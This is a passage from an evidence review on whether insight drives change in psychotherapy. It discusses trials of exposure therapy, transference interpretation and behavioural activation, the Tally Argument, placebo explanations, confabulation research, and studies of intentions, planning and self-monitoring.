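Treatments that work directly on behaviour are a better place to look for improvement that comes before insight. In exposure therapy for OCD, patients face what they fear without performing their usual ritual. The man who washes his hands forty times a day might touch a door handle and then not wash. *Concentrated ERP for Patients With Difficult-to-Treat OCD* (Tjelle, Hansen and colleagues, 2025) reports results from 163 patients who did this intensively over four days. Their average symptom severity fell from 27 to 12 on a 40-point scale, and their insight improved too.

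In the year after treatment, patients lost about 77% of their average gain in insight but only about 13% of their improvement in symptoms. This suggests that changed behaviour can produce insight, and that patients can stay better even if the insight fades. But more than half of the patients already had excellent insight before treatment, so the average had little room to improve. The study also had no untreated comparison group.

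Patients who gained more insight during the four days had milder OCD at the end of treatment, three months later and a year later. Insight may have helped them to stay well, or the exposure may have worked better for some patients, who then gained more insight and had fewer symptoms.

In psychosis, insight and recovery are harder to separate. *Changes in insight and outcome over the early course of first-episode psychosis* (Lopez-Morinigo, Diaz-Caneja and colleagues, 2026) used data from the OPTiMiSE trial, in which 443 people took the same antipsychotic drug for four weeks. The proportion in remission rose from 10% at the start to 67% among those assessed at four weeks. Each one-point gain in insight on a seven-point scale was associated with about twice the odds of remission.

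Both changes took place during the same four weeks, so this result favours neither order. The drug could easily have caused both. Weaker delusions and better insight also overlap in meaning. A man who stops believing that his neighbours are poisoning his food has both, but they may be two descriptions of one change.

In the OPTiMiSE data, people with better insight at the start were also slightly more depressed (a correlation of 0.16) and slightly more suicidal (0.10). Better insight at the start was associated with more depression four weeks later, but a gain in insight during those weeks was not. Perhaps recognising a serious illness is demoralising, but less so for people who come to recognise it while treatment is working.

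Depression could also have come first. Lopez-Morinigo and colleagues note that depressed people may recall bad experiences, including being ill, more readily and so score higher on insight. Their model of depression at four weeks included general measures of illness but no separate measure of depression at the start. Some patients may have had both insight and depression at the start and stayed depressed.

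Other studies have also found this link with low mood. *Clinical and cognitive insight in schizophrenia*, a review, cites meta-analyses in which patients with better insight into their illness tended to have slightly more depression and a poorer quality of life. Hopelessness and low self-esteem appear to connect insight with depression, and the strength of the link varies with how much patients have accepted the stigma of their illness.

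In OCD, the pattern is reversed. Gan, He and colleagues combined 20 studies and found that patients with poorer insight were more depressed and that their symptoms improved less with treatment. The difference may depend on what the patient recognises. Seeing that his hands are clean makes an OCD patient's fear less believable, whereas a patient who accepts that he has schizophrenia takes on a frightening diagnosis.

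### Why coming first does not make insight the cause

Even when insight comes before relief, a third factor, such as growing trust in the therapist, may have produced both. Subtracting each patient's average scores removes only the influence of things that stay the same during therapy, so it wouldn't rule out this explanation.

Researchers can measure trust and adjust for it, and doing so can change the result a great deal. In the German study, Rubel and colleagues found that coping skills, the alliance and emotional involvement each predicted improvement by the next session when tested separately. When the researchers tested all three together, only coping skills still predicted improvement, although they helped more when the alliance was good. The study did not measure insight, so we don't know whether insight would still have predicted improvement in the combined test.

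Adjustment also works only for factors that researchers have measured well. A more direct approach is to raise insight on purpose and see whether improvement follows. Jennissen and colleagues recommend such studies, in which researchers vary what therapists do in order to change how much insight patients gain.

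## What do randomised trials show about insight as a cause?

Randomised trials provide some support for the idea that insight causes change, but they also suggest that patients can improve without therapy that aims at insight. In a Norwegian trial of the kind Jennissen and colleagues recommend, a technique meant to increase insight made no difference on average, although it seemed to help patients with a history of poor relationships. In an influential trial of cognitive therapy for depression, patients did about as well when therapists left out all work on the patients' thoughts.

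Both were dismantling trials, which compare a treatment with the same treatment minus one component. *Are the parts as good as the whole* explains that if the missing component is an active ingredient, patients without it should do worse. Researchers first used this design to find out which parts of systematic desensitisation mattered.

### The Norwegian trial

The Norwegian researchers removed transference interpretation, in which a therapist links a patient's reactions to the therapist with the patient's patterns in other relationships. Suppose a patient gets a headache after a colleague leaves her with most of the work. Her therapist might suggest that she is angry and finds it hard to tell the colleague. To make this a transference interpretation, he would ask whether she also feels that he isn't doing his share in therapy and finds that hard to say too.

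Many analysts regard such comments as the core of their treatment. *Exploration of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Psychotherapy* (2014), by Per Høglend, who led the Norwegian trial, lists eight studies that counted these comments and found that more frequent comments were associated with worse results. But therapists tend to make more of them when a patient is difficult and the therapy is going badly, so these studies can't show whether the comments did any harm.

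Random assignment removes this problem. In *Analysis of the Patient-Therapist Relationship in Dynamic Psychotherapy*, Høglend, Amlo and colleagues (2006) randomly assigned 100 outpatients to a year of weekly psychodynamic therapy, 52 with transference interpretations and 48 without. The patients had depression, anxiety, personality disorders or trouble with relationships, and their main problem had lasted about nine years on average.

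Seven experienced therapists each treated patients in both groups, after training for up to four years to deliver the two versions of the therapy equally well. In one group they aimed to make one to three transference interpretations per session. In the other they interpreted the same kinds of pattern, but only in relationships outside therapy. Clinicians who listened to recordings scored the use of transference techniques at 8.1 out of 20 in the first group and 0.9 in the second, but found no difference in how supportive or skilful the therapists were.

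The comparison group therefore also received therapy aimed at insight. The trial tests whether one way of pursuing insight adds anything to the others, which is a narrower question than whether insight helps at all.

The main outcome was the Psychodynamic Functioning Scales, on which clinicians score patients from 1 to 100 after an interview. The six scales cover family relationships, friendships, romantic relationships, tolerance for feelings, problem solving and insight itself. Patients also filled in questionnaires about their symptoms and their problems with other people.

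On average, the two groups improved about equally. Patients who received transference interpretations rose from 62.9 to 69.7 on the main outcome, and the others rose from 63.3 to 69.4, on a scale where normal functioning starts at 71. Symptoms and problems with other people did not differ significantly either. Both groups had improved a little more at follow-ups one and three years after therapy, and still did not differ significantly. The researchers designed the trial to detect a difference of about half a standard deviation, so it could have missed a small average benefit.

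### Which patients benefited?

Before treatment, clinicians rated each patient's lifelong pattern of relationships, including whether the patient had ever had a stable and mutual one. Among the 44 patients with poorer histories, those who received transference interpretations ended therapy 3.2 points higher on the main outcome than those who did not (90% confidence interval 0.5 to 5.8). Among the 55 with better histories, there was little difference, and it slightly favoured therapy without the interpretations. The researchers had expected patients with better histories to gain more, because they thought the others might find transference interpretation too upsetting.

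The woman who avoids conflict might have been one of the patients with a poor history. She told her therapist that she and her sisters never argued. He replied that her mother had been afraid of conflict and that she had learned to be afraid too. He added that she might also feel let down with him and withdraw without getting irritated. She answered that she needed to think about what she felt. By the end of therapy she had improved to a clinically significant degree.

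The evidence for this subgroup is suggestive but weak. The researchers chose the relationship scale in advance, which makes a chance finding less likely, but the result contradicted their prediction. It also met only the looser 10% threshold they had set for subgroups (p = 0.08). Insight was one of the six scales in the outcome, so some of the advantage may have been greater insight itself. A six-point difference in insight alone would raise the average by one point.

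The advantage was 3.0 points one year after therapy and 2.2 points two years later, when it was no longer significant even at the 10% threshold. Høglend's review reports that patients who did not receive transference interpretations had about four times as much specialist mental health treatment during the follow-up. This extra treatment may have narrowed the gap, and it could also be a sign that these patients were doing worse.

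*Recovery and Nonrecovery After Psychotherapy With Transference Interpretation* (2018) reports a much larger difference in a smaller group. Among 22 women with poor relationship histories, six of the eleven who received transference interpretations recovered, compared with none of the eleven who did not receive them. Sex was not one of the two characteristics the researchers had chosen in advance. There are so many ways to divide 100 patients that some small groups will show large differences by chance, so a new trial would have to confirm this difference.

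The closest trial to a replication, *The first experimental study of transference work–in teenagers (FEST–IT)* (Ulberg, Hummelen and colleagues, 2021), randomly assigned 70 depressed patients aged 16 to 18 to psychodynamic therapy with or without discussion of their relationship with the therapist. One withdrew before starting treatment. Patients attended about 18 of the 28 sessions offered. The two groups again did not differ significantly in overall functioning.

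Depression, a secondary outcome, fell further in the group that discussed the relationship, but only after the first twelve weeks. A year after therapy, clinicians scored that group's depression at 7.1 on average, against 12.3 in the comparison group. These averages come from only 43 of the 69 patients. The newer result offers some support for the technique, but it does not repeat the adult trial's most relevant finding, a possible benefit in functioning among patients with poor relationships.

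### Did greater insight produce the benefit?

In 2010, Johansson, Høglend and colleagues tested whether insight explained the benefit in the adult trial. According to Hersoug's *Banebrytende norsk forskning på overføringsfenomener*, insight rose about twice as much during therapy with transference interpretations as during therapy without them. Among patients with poor relationship histories, this gain accounted for much of the long-term improvement in relationships with family, friends and partners. The researchers concluded that insight mediated the benefit.

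A mediation analysis multiplies two numbers. The first, path *a*, is how much the treatment raises insight. The second, path *b*, is how much better the outcome is for each extra point of insight among patients who received the same treatment. The invented trial below has equal numbers of patients in each row.

| Invented average gains | Insight | Relationships |
|---|---|---|
| Without transference interpretation, less motivated | 2 | 1 |
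| Without transference interpretation, more motivated | 6 | 3 |
| With transference interpretation, less motivated | 6 | 4 |
| With transference interpretation, more motivated | 10 | 6 |

Patients gain 8 points of insight on average with transference interpretation and 4 without it, so *a* is 4. Within each treatment, patients who gain 4 more points of insight gain 2 more points in relationships, so *b* is 0.5. Multiplying them gives 2 points. The total effect of the treatment on relationships is 3 points, because the averages are 5 and 2. The remaining point is the direct effect, which reaches relationships by some route other than insight:

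total effect = direct effect + (*a* × *b*), or 3 = 1 + (4 × 0.5)

This table could come from a trial in which insight has no effect on relationships. Suppose motivated patients gain 4 more points of insight because they think harder about themselves, and 2 more points in relationships because they make more effort with their families. Suppose also that transference interpretation adds 4 points of insight and, separately, 3 points in relationships, perhaps because patients practise speaking frankly to someone. Adding these numbers to the first row produces every other row exactly, but an analyst would still conclude that insight produced 2 of the 3 points that interpretation added in relationships.

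This can happen because the trial randomises who receives transference interpretation but not how much insight each patient gains. The two groups should be alike in motivation, so the total effect and path *a* are both fair estimates of what the treatment causes. Path *b* is only a correlation between insight and outcome within the groups, and anything that raises both can produce it.

Two patients from the trial show how hard it is to separate insight from other causes. *Recovery and Nonrecovery After Psychotherapy With Transference Interpretation* describes two women it calls Anne and Jayne. Both had poor relationship histories, received transference interpretations from the same therapist, and began with an insight score of 62. Anne's score rose to 72 by the end of therapy and 80 three years later, and she recovered on every outcome measure. Jayne's fell to 50 during therapy and later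 reached 65. She improved somewhat but did not recover on any measure.

Insight may explain this result, but the two cases also differed in other ways, any of which might have affected both how much each woman understood and how well she recovered. Anne began with more motivation, scoring 6.2 out of 8 against Jayne's 4.8, and had grown up in a more secure home. She was also more open in sessions, while the therapist had more negative feelings towards Jayne and tried harder to control the conversation.

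Adjusting for motivation would still not account for causes that nobody has measured. Høglend acknowledges in his review that the real cause could be "some unknown variable correlated with insight".

A stronger alliance between patient and therapist could have improved both insight and relationships. One research group found that transference interpretation helped most when patients had both poor relationship histories and a weak alliance with the therapist. Talking openly about the strain between patient and therapist may have repaired the alliance.

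Another is practice. The review includes part of a session with a woman who found it hard to refuse anyone. That morning she had cut short a phone call from her mother, and she had told the therapist that their next appointment would have to move. The therapist pointed out that she used to fear rejection or punishment if she set limits, and suggested that she was becoming less afraid. The comment may have given her an insight, but she had already set a limit with the therapist and seen that he did not punish her, which might have helped even if he had said nothing.

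Clinicians scored insight and relationships after the same interviews, so a patient who made a good impression could score well on both. They scored insight only at the start and end of therapy and at the follow-ups. By the end of therapy, patients with poor histories who had received transference interpretations already had most of their advantage, so the trial can't show whether insight or relationships improved first during the year of therapy. Studies that measure patients from session to session are better suited to that question.

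Høglend and Hagtvet's 2019 reanalysis of the trial partly addresses the worry about impressions. They used two measures of long-term outcome, one from clinicians and one from patients' questionnaires. They also tested a second possible mediator, tolerance for feelings, which they treat as a form of emotional awareness. For both outcome measures, the best-fitting model was one in which transference interpretation helped patients with poor histories by increasing their insight and tolerance for feelings. Part of insight's apparent effect on relationships came through tolerance for feelings.

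This fits the old suspicion that intellectual insight is not enough. A woman who understands why she dreads arguments may find her husband's anger easier to bear, and so be able to stay in the room and tell him what she wants. However, the trial measured changes in insight and tolerance over the same year of therapy, so patients might have learned to bear their feelings first, and then come to understand them because they no longer had to avoid them. Høglend and Hagtvet tested several alternative models and could rule some out "with some confidence", but they couldn't rule out causes that were missing from their models.

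In another trial, described in Høglend's review, researchers randomly assigned 90 patients with borderline personality disorder, which involves unstable moods and relationships, to one of three therapies. Only one therapy focused on the transference. It improved patients' reflective function, their ability to make sense of behaviour in terms of feelings and intentions, more than the others did. Yet the three therapies did not differ significantly on the main outcomes, which covered symptoms and functioning. A treatment can therefore produce more understanding than others without clearly producing more improvement. The extra understanding may still have been useful, because the other two therapies may have helped in ways that did not depend on reflective function.

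### Cognitive therapy without the work on thoughts

Cognitive therapists also expect patients to improve by understanding something about themselves, though they look mainly for mistaken beliefs. In the theory Aaron Beck and colleagues set out in 1979, depressed people hold deep negative beliefs about themselves, called core schemas, which cause automatic thoughts in everyday situations. Changing these thoughts and beliefs should relieve the depression.

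*A component analysis of cognitive-behavioral treatment for depression* (Jacobson, Dobson and colleagues, 1996) tested this theory by randomly assigning 150 outpatients with major depression to one of three treatments. The simplest was behavioural activation, in which patients plan and carry out activities likely to lift their mood. The second added training in noticing and changing automatic thoughts. The third was full cognitive therapy, which also worked on core schemas.

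In behavioural activation, the man who became depressed because he thought a friend was ignoring him might arrange to play football on Saturday and ring the friend on Sunday. The second treatment would also teach him to ask what evidence he has that she dislikes him. In full cognitive therapy, he would also examine his belief that everyone eventually rejects him. This last step comes closest to insight as psychodynamic therapists use the term, because it concerns a pattern across many relationships. If Beck's theory is right, he should do best with the full treatment.

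In a later account of the trial, Jacobson and colleagues write that behavioural activation performed as well as the full treatment, both in relieving depression and in preventing relapse over two years. The follow-up addresses a possible objection from defenders of cognitive therapy, that activity lifts mood for a while but patients relapse unless their beliefs change. Jacobson and colleagues concluded that the results challenged the idea that therapists must directly confront and change core schemas.

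The trial is good evidence against a large advantage for examining thoughts, but much weaker evidence against a small one. With about fifty patients in each group, it would have missed a true difference of 0.3 standard deviations about two times in three. The comparison of relapse rates is even less certain because it includes only patients who had recovered.

Rehm (2009), in *Looking at the components of treatment for depression*, argues that the results do not necessarily show that activation is the essential part of cognitive therapy. All three groups received activation, so the trial never tested what happens without it. The trial also had no untreated group. If patients improved mainly because they had regular meetings with someone who gave them hope, removing the work on thoughts would make no difference, and removing the activities might make none either.

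Later research has supported behavioural activation as a treatment, though its advantage over cognitive therapy is less certain. Dimidjian, Hollon and colleagues (2006), in *Randomized trial of behavioral activation, cognitive therapy, and antidepressant medication*, compared the three treatments in adults with major depression. Their results again favoured activation and suggested it works better than cognitive therapy when depression is severe. But according to Lorenzo-Luaces and Dobson (2019), in *Is Behavioral Activation (BA) More Effective than Cognitive Therapy (CT)*, nobody had replicated this advantage. They call the 2006 trial a conceptual replication, a test of the same idea with a different design. Because the trial compared separate treatments rather than removing parts from one, it is weaker evidence of what each part contributes.

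Together, these trials suggest that depressed patients can improve without a therapist helping them examine their thoughts. Examining thoughts may still be useful, because there may be more than one way to recover. The man might recover because he sees that his belief is false, or because he starts playing football again. If either can be enough, removing one from therapy need not reduce the number of patients who recover, as long as the other is still available to them.

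### Could activation work by producing insight?

Someone who believes in insight can reasonably reply that patients in these trials may still gain it when the sessions leave out work on thoughts. When the man rings his friend, she may be pleased to hear from him and explain that she has been ill. He may then realise, without a therapist's help, that he often takes silence for rejection. He would then have improved through insight, and might find it more convincing because he had seen the evidence himself.

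Some evidence supports the first part of this reply. Cautela's patients and the patients with OCD whom Tjelle and colleagues studied gained some insight during behavioural treatment, though the insight may have been only a by-product of improvement.

The reply also makes the theory harder to test. If its defenders credit insight both when patients improve after talking about their beliefs and when they improve after playing football, no comparison of the two treatments could count against the theory. To make it testable, they would have to predict how much insight patients should gain from activation, and accept that they are wrong if patients who gain less insight improve just as much.

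Measuring insight in both treatments would be a start. If patients gained much less insight from activation than from full cognitive therapy but recovered equally well, the reply would look weak. If they gained as much, the reply would remain possible, but the problem with path *b* would recur, because the patients who learned the most from their activities might have been the ones who did the most or had the kindest friends.

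A better trial would change how much insight patients gain while keeping their activities the same. Everyone would follow the same activation programme. In the last fifteen minutes of each session, half of the patients, chosen at random, would discuss what the week's activities had taught them about their patterns. The others would talk with the same therapist about something unrelated to themselves, so that both groups got equal attention. Raters who did not know each patient's group would score insight every few weeks. Other researchers would record what patients did over the following year, such as how often they contacted friends or turned down invitations.

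If the discussions raised insight and patients then behaved differently, the case that insight is a cause would be much stronger. If behaviour stayed the same despite the increase in insight, the extra insight would look like a by-product, at least in patients who are already active. If the discussions failed to raise insight, the result would not be evidence either way.

Even if the result were positive, insight might not be the cause, because the discussions might also give patients hope or bring them closer to the therapist. Researchers could reduce this doubt by adding a group that pursued insight in a different way, such as a private writing exercise. If the two methods had similar effects on both insight and behaviour, a side effect of one method would be a less likely explanation. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 0.3 standard deviations between two groups, the trial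 would need about 175 patients in each, more than three times as many as in either arm of the Norwegian trial.

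## Must an insight be true, and does it work without practice?

An insight probably doesn't have to be true to help, and even a true one is often not enough to change behaviour. The evidence for both points is mostly indirect, since it comes more from experiments on placebos, intentions and plans than from therapy.

Whether an insight is accurate, whether it helps and whether it is enough on its own are separate questions, and evidence on one may not settle the others. The woman who avoids conflict believes she learned to do so because her father left home after arguments. Even if she is right, knowing this may not change her behaviour. The explanation could also help despite being wrong, perhaps by giving her the confidence to disagree with her husband. And even if it helps, she may still need to practise disagreeing.

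### Freud's argument that only true insights cure

Freud's critics said that patients accepted his interpretations because he had suggested them, much as Bandura later complained of "social conversion". If the critics were right, a patient's agreement was no evidence that an interpretation was true. Freud replied in 1917 that suggestion might make patients agree but could not cure them. He thought treatment would resolve a patient's conflicts only if the analyst's ideas "tally with what is real in him".

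The philosopher Adolf Grünbaum called this reply the Tally Argument in his 1984 book *The Foundations of Psychoanalysis*. In his reconstruction, Freud claimed that only psychoanalysis can give patients correct insight into the unconscious causes of a neurosis, and that nobody recovers lastingly without that insight. If both claims are true, any patient who recovers lastingly in analysis must have gained correct insight, so Freud could treat his cures as evidence for his interpretations. The claims also imply that nobody recovers lastingly without psychoanalysis.

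That last consequence made the argument easy to refute. Grünbaum admired Freud for seeing that he needed an answer to the charge of suggestion, and called him "a sophisticated methodologist" for it. Derksen disputes that compliment in *Does the Tally Argument Make Freud a Sophisticated Methodologist?*. Despite his admiration, Grünbaum thought Freud's answer failed. According to *The “Tally Argument” and the Validation of Psychoanalysis*, Grünbaum was repeating the classic charge against Freud, that things other than insight can explain whatever success psychoanalysis has.

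The results of rival therapies support this charge. *Insight Into Insight in Psychotherapy* notes that most meta-analyses find different kinds of therapy about equally effective, though it adds that they may be equally ineffective. *Placebo Effects in Psychotherapy* (Enck and Zipfel, 2019) uses the common name for this finding, the "dodo bird verdict", after the Dodo in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland*, who declares that everyone has won. Freud's two claims cannot both be true if patients recover lastingly with therapists who reject his explanations, or with almost no explanation, as in the dismantling trial of cognitive therapy.

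A defender of Freud could accept that psychoanalysis is not the only source of correct insight but still claim that patients need correct insight to recover. Perhaps patients in other therapies work out the truth for themselves, as the man might when he rings his friend. Placebo treatments are harder to reconcile with this defence, because their designers try to leave out anything that could produce insight. If patients recover just as well with a placebo, correct insight seems unnecessary.

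It is hard to design a good placebo for psychotherapy. A therapist always knows which treatment they are giving. Enck and Zipfel also point out that time with a therapist can be an important part of psychotherapy, whereas researchers would treat it as a side issue in a drug trial. In one trial of CBT for depressed older people, therapists in the comparison group had to talk about neutral topics such as hobbies and sport, with little attention to feelings. Patients might reasonably have doubted that this would help. A therapy that does better than such conversations may do so because it gives patients hope or lets them talk about their feelings.

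Comparable results also don't show why each therapy works, since two therapies could have the same success rate for different reasons. In *Freud's ‘Tally’ Argument, Placebo Control Treatments, and the Evaluation of Psychotherapy*, John Greenwood separates the question of whether a therapy is effective from whether its theory explains the effect. The results of rival therapies and placebos are therefore strong evidence against the view that true insight is necessary, but true insight may still be what helps some patients.

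### Can a false explanation help?

The philosopher David Jopling went further than Grünbaum. In *Placebo insight* (2001), he calls it implausible that insights must be true to be effective. He also doubts that insight-oriented therapies reliably give clients self-knowledge. On his view, an explanation might work like a sugar pill, by helping someone who believes in it.

Suppose the woman's father never left home for days at a time, and she pieced the memory together from her mother's complaints about him. Her explanation might still help. If she had always thought of herself as weak, she might now see her habit as something she learned and could unlearn, and tell her husband for the first time that she doesn't want to move house.

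However, her insight describes a habit (she gives way when her husband raises his voice) as well as explaining its origin, and she would need to be right about the habit. If she in fact gave way mainly to her sister, she would be trying to change the wrong relationship. Jopling's claim is therefore more plausible for explanations of where a habit came from than for descriptions of the habit itself.

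Gaab, Kossowsky and colleagues (2019), in *Effects and Components of Placebos with a Psychological Treatment Rationale*, tested whether an invented psychological explanation could make people feel better. In three experiments with 421 healthy volunteers, mostly psychology students, everyone watched a silent video of moving green shapes. The experimenters told some of them that the video was a treatment that worked because green activated "early conditioned emotional schemata", and described made-up scientific evidence for this. Some experimenters gave the explanation in a neutral, technical manner, and others in a warm, friendly one. A comparison group was told only that the video was there to make their session as long as everyone else's.

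In the first experiment, people who heard the explanation from a warm experimenter felt about 0.9 standard deviations (a measure of how widely scores are spread) calmer immediately afterwards. The comparison group barely changed. The second experiment measured stress over several days. Stress fell by 1.2 standard deviations within about three days in the group with the explanation and the warm experimenter, but most of that benefit had gone a week after the second session.

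The third experiment was the largest, with 258 people, and added a group who met a warm experimenter but heard no explanation. Stress did not differ significantly between the groups at first. A week after the second session, it had fallen by 0.4 standard deviations among people who had both the explanation and the warm experimenter, and had not fallen in any other group. The experimenter's warmth alone therefore can't explain the result.

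Gaab and colleagues conclude that the placebo worked only when the experimenter was warm. Most of their results fit this conclusion, but in the first experiment people who heard the explanation from a neutral experimenter also became calmer, by about 0.7 standard deviations.

These experiments are a limited test of Jopling's claim. The volunteers had no mental disorder, and the only outcomes were their own reports of mood and stress. Someone who liked the experimenter may have wanted to give an encouraging answer. The explanation was about a video, whereas an insight is about the patient's own life. To test false insights directly, researchers would have to mislead patients about their own past or habits, which would be hard to justify. So there is fair evidence that a false explanation of a treatment can make people say they feel better, but much less evidence that a false insight can change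 what they do.

### How well do people know their own reasons?

Jopling's other doubt, about whether therapy produces real self-knowledge, fits a well-known set of experiments on how people explain themselves. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes one in which 52 passers-by were asked which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people tended to prefer those further to the right, choosing the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most.

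Nobody mentioned position when the interviewers asked for reasons, and virtually everyone denied that it might have mattered when asked directly, usually with "a worried glance at the interviewer". Nisbett and Wilson suspected that people had carried over a habit from shopping around, that of holding off on choosing the first things they see.

Nisbett and Wilson argued that people often explain their behaviour by looking for a plausible cause, and are right only when that cause happens to be the real one. They tested this more directly in another experiment, in which students read part of a novel where a drunken mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Leaving a description of the baby's messy crib out of some copies made no detectable difference to how moving students found the story, but 86% of those who read the description said it had increased the impact. Students who had not read it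 predicted almost the same effect as those readers reported.

The readers' reports were therefore no more accurate than an outsider's guess, so they fail the kind of check that Blandfort and Pawar apply to language models. The woman's account of her childhood might fail it too.

People may even defend choices they never made. *People confabulate with high confidence* describes experiments in which participants picked the more attractive of two faces and then had to justify their choice. On some trials, the researchers showed them the face they had rejected, and participants explained why they found it more attractive.

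The main criticism of the stocking experiment is that it tests the wrong kind of knowledge. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that people may be unaware of what caused a decision but still aware of how they made it. For example, a shopper might correctly report that she felt each pair in turn and that the last seemed smoothest, and be wrong only about why it seemed so.

Newer experiments support this distinction. In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) asked people to choose between options that differed in several ways, such as rental homes, and then say how they thought they had decided. The researchers inferred from the choices which method each person had used. The accuracy of people's reports varied a lot, but across five studies they were often highly accurate, and more accurate than a group of decision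 scientists had predicted.

Nisbett and Wilson also admitted several weaknesses. They had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, although their own guesses about what would influence people were no better than the participants'. Some shoppers may have denied the effect of position because they didn't want to look silly. The experiments also could not rule out that people would do better with coaching, or if someone interrupted them mid-decision and asked them to pay attention.

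Therapy offers something like that coaching. If the woman agrees with her therapist too quickly and he asks what just happened, she may learn to report accurately that she was afraid of annoying him. She is much less likely to find out whether her father's departures caused the fear, because she can't see how she would have turned out if her father had stayed. Patients are therefore probably right more often about how a pattern works than about where it began. Knowing how it works is also more important if they want to behave differently.

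### Freud's "working through"

Freud was sure that insight could be accurate, but he didn't expect it to work at once. In 1914 he described beginners in analysis who complained that they had told a patient about a resistance and nothing had changed. He answered that naming a resistance does not end it. The patient needs time to become familiar with it and to continue the treatment in spite of it, which Freud called working through.

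The woman might realise in one session that she has been agreeing with her therapist to keep him happy. The following week she does it again, and they talk about it again. A month later she stops herself halfway through agreeing and tells him she thinks he is wrong.

By then she has had the same insight several times, but she has also practised disagreeing, so Freud's account can't show whether insight or practice changes behaviour. A behaviour therapist would attribute most of the change to the practice. A defender of insight would reply that she could not have caught herself without knowing what to look for.

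### How much does wanting to change achieve?

Ellis compared intellectual insight to an idle New Year's resolution, and psychologists have measured how much people's behaviour changes when their intentions do. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioural intentions engender behavior change?*, combined 47 experiments that randomly assigned people either to a treatment that strengthened their intention to do something or to a comparison group, and then measured what they did. On average, the treatments changed intentions by *d* = 0.66 and behaviour by *d* = 0.36.

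The statistic *d* expresses the difference between two groups in standard deviations, so that researchers can compare outcomes measured in different units:

*d* = (average of treated group − average of comparison group) ÷ standard deviation

Suppose people in the comparison group exercise for three hours a week on average, with a standard deviation of two hours. A *d* of 0.36 would mean that the treated group averages about 43 minutes more a week. If the scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen person from the treated group would exercise more than a randomly chosen person from the comparison group about 60% of the time. With no effect, the figure would be 50%, and for intentions, where *d* was 0.66, it would be 68%. By convention, psychologists call a *d* of 0.2 small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

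People who want to change more do change more, but by much less than their intentions suggest. Later reviews, which Conner and Norman (2025) summarise in *Attitudes, Intentions and Behavior Change*, found the same gap, though its size varied. In 11 experiments on physical activity, intentions changed by 0.45 and behaviour by only 0.15. In 25 experiments on physical activity or healthy eating, the figures were 0.64 and 0.41.

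The true gap may be somewhat smaller, because the reviewers included only experiments in which intentions had changed significantly. Choosing experiments this way tends to favour those that overestimate the change in intentions.

However, stronger intentions may not explain all of the change in behaviour. Webb and Sheeran also found 15 experiments in which the treatment did not significantly strengthen intentions, yet behaviour still changed by 0.20. These treatments must have worked in some other way, perhaps by making people more confident that they could change, and the same could be true of some of the 47 experiments. But experiments that strengthened intentions more also tended to change behaviour more, which suggests that intentions contributed.

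Conner and Norman report one study in which intentions correlated with behaviour at 0.60 among people whose intentions stayed stable, but only at 0.27 among people whose intentions shifted. This may be one reason working through takes so long. A patient who leaves a session determined to speak up may feel less sure by the weekend, and returning to the same problem for months could steady her resolve.

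Feelings about a behaviour also appear to matter more than judgements about its benefits. Conner and Norman cite a meta-analysis in which people who found a behaviour pleasant were more likely to change than people who merely thought it worthwhile, although both links were weak. This fits Ellis's view that insight is more useful when it has emotional force. The woman may agree that honesty would be good for her marriage, but if arguments still terrify her, agreeing may do little to change how she behaves.

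These experiments are about intentions rather than insights, so they test only one way insight might work. A patient can understand a pattern without wanting to change it. Insight might also do more than strengthen an intention, for example by showing the patient which moments to watch for. But if insight changes behaviour mainly by making people want to change, these reviews suggest the effect will usually be modest.

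### Adding a specific plan

A plan can narrow the gap between what people intend and what they do. Gollwitzer and Oettingen (2011) distinguish an ordinary goal, such as "I want to be more honest with my husband", from an implementation intention, which is an if-then plan for when, where and how to act on the goal. The woman might decide, "If my throat tightens when he raises his voice, then I will say that I see it differently."

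The plan links a cue to a response in advance, so the cue prompts the response and she doesn't have to decide mid-argument what to do. Gollwitzer and Oettingen cite a 2006 meta-analysis of 94 studies, with more than 8,000 people, in which forming such plans helped people reach their goals (*d* = 0.65). In the exercise example, that would be an extra 78 minutes a week.

This figure may be too high for some purposes. Across 642 tests, including more recent ones, average effects ranged from 0.27 to 0.66 depending on the kind of outcome. The plans worked better when people were highly motivated to reach the goal and when they rehearsed the plan, so someone who doesn't much want to change will probably gain little from deciding when to act.

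Insight and planning could therefore help each other. Understanding how avoidance has harmed her marriage might give the woman the motivation for a plan, and therapy might have taught her to notice her throat tightening, which she can use as a cue. But she could have made the same plan without any theory about her father, for example if a friend who had watched her argue had suggested it.

Researchers could test whether insight adds anything by helping all patients make if-then plans and randomly assigning half to also explore the origins of their habit.

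### Watching or predicting one's own behaviour

People can also change by keeping track of what they do, even if they never learn why they do it. The woman might make a mark in a notebook each evening she gave way to her husband. This would make her more aware of her habit without necessarily giving her insight into it.

In *Does Monitoring Goal Progress Promote Goal Attainment?*, Harkin, Webb and colleagues (2016) combined 138 randomised trials (19,951 participants) of treatments that encouraged people to monitor their progress towards a goal. The treatments made people monitor themselves far more (*d* = 1.98) and moderately improved their success in reaching the goal (*d* = 0.40). The effect on behaviour is about as large as the one Webb and Sheeran found for treatments that strengthened intentions.

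Monitoring may work because it shows people how far they are from what they want, and it may also work because other people are watching. Harkin and colleagues found larger effects when people reported their results or made them public, and when they physically recorded them. If the woman shows her notebook to her therapist every week, she may speak up more at home partly because a full page of marks would embarrass her.

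Asking people to predict their own behaviour is a much weaker treatment. In one experiment, when researchers asked students whether they intended to exercise, the proportion who said two months later that they had exercised rose from 14% to 26%. Psychologists call this the question-behaviour effect. *The impact of asking intention or self-prediction questions on subsequent behaviour* (Wood, Conner and colleagues, 2015) combined 116 tests and found an average effect of *d* = 0.24. Asking people to predict what they would do had a larger effect (0.29) than asking what they intended to do (0.12). For risky or undesirable behaviour, such as illegal drug use, the effect was close to zero.

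These figures are probably too high. When Wood and colleagues adjusted for studies that researchers may have left unpublished, the overall effect fell to 0.15. In *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020) looked only at randomised trials on health, with about 104,000 people in 43 studies, and found an effect of 0.06. In the exercise example, that would add about seven minutes a week.

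Six of those trials had published their plans in advance, which makes it harder for researchers to pick out favourable results afterwards. Their combined effect was −0.02, essentially zero, compared with 0.09 in the other 37. But the results of the six varied a good deal, and Miles and colleagues still found a small effect (0.07) in the trials with a low risk of bias. A small effect may exist for some kinds of behaviour, but a question alone is unlikely to change a habit much.

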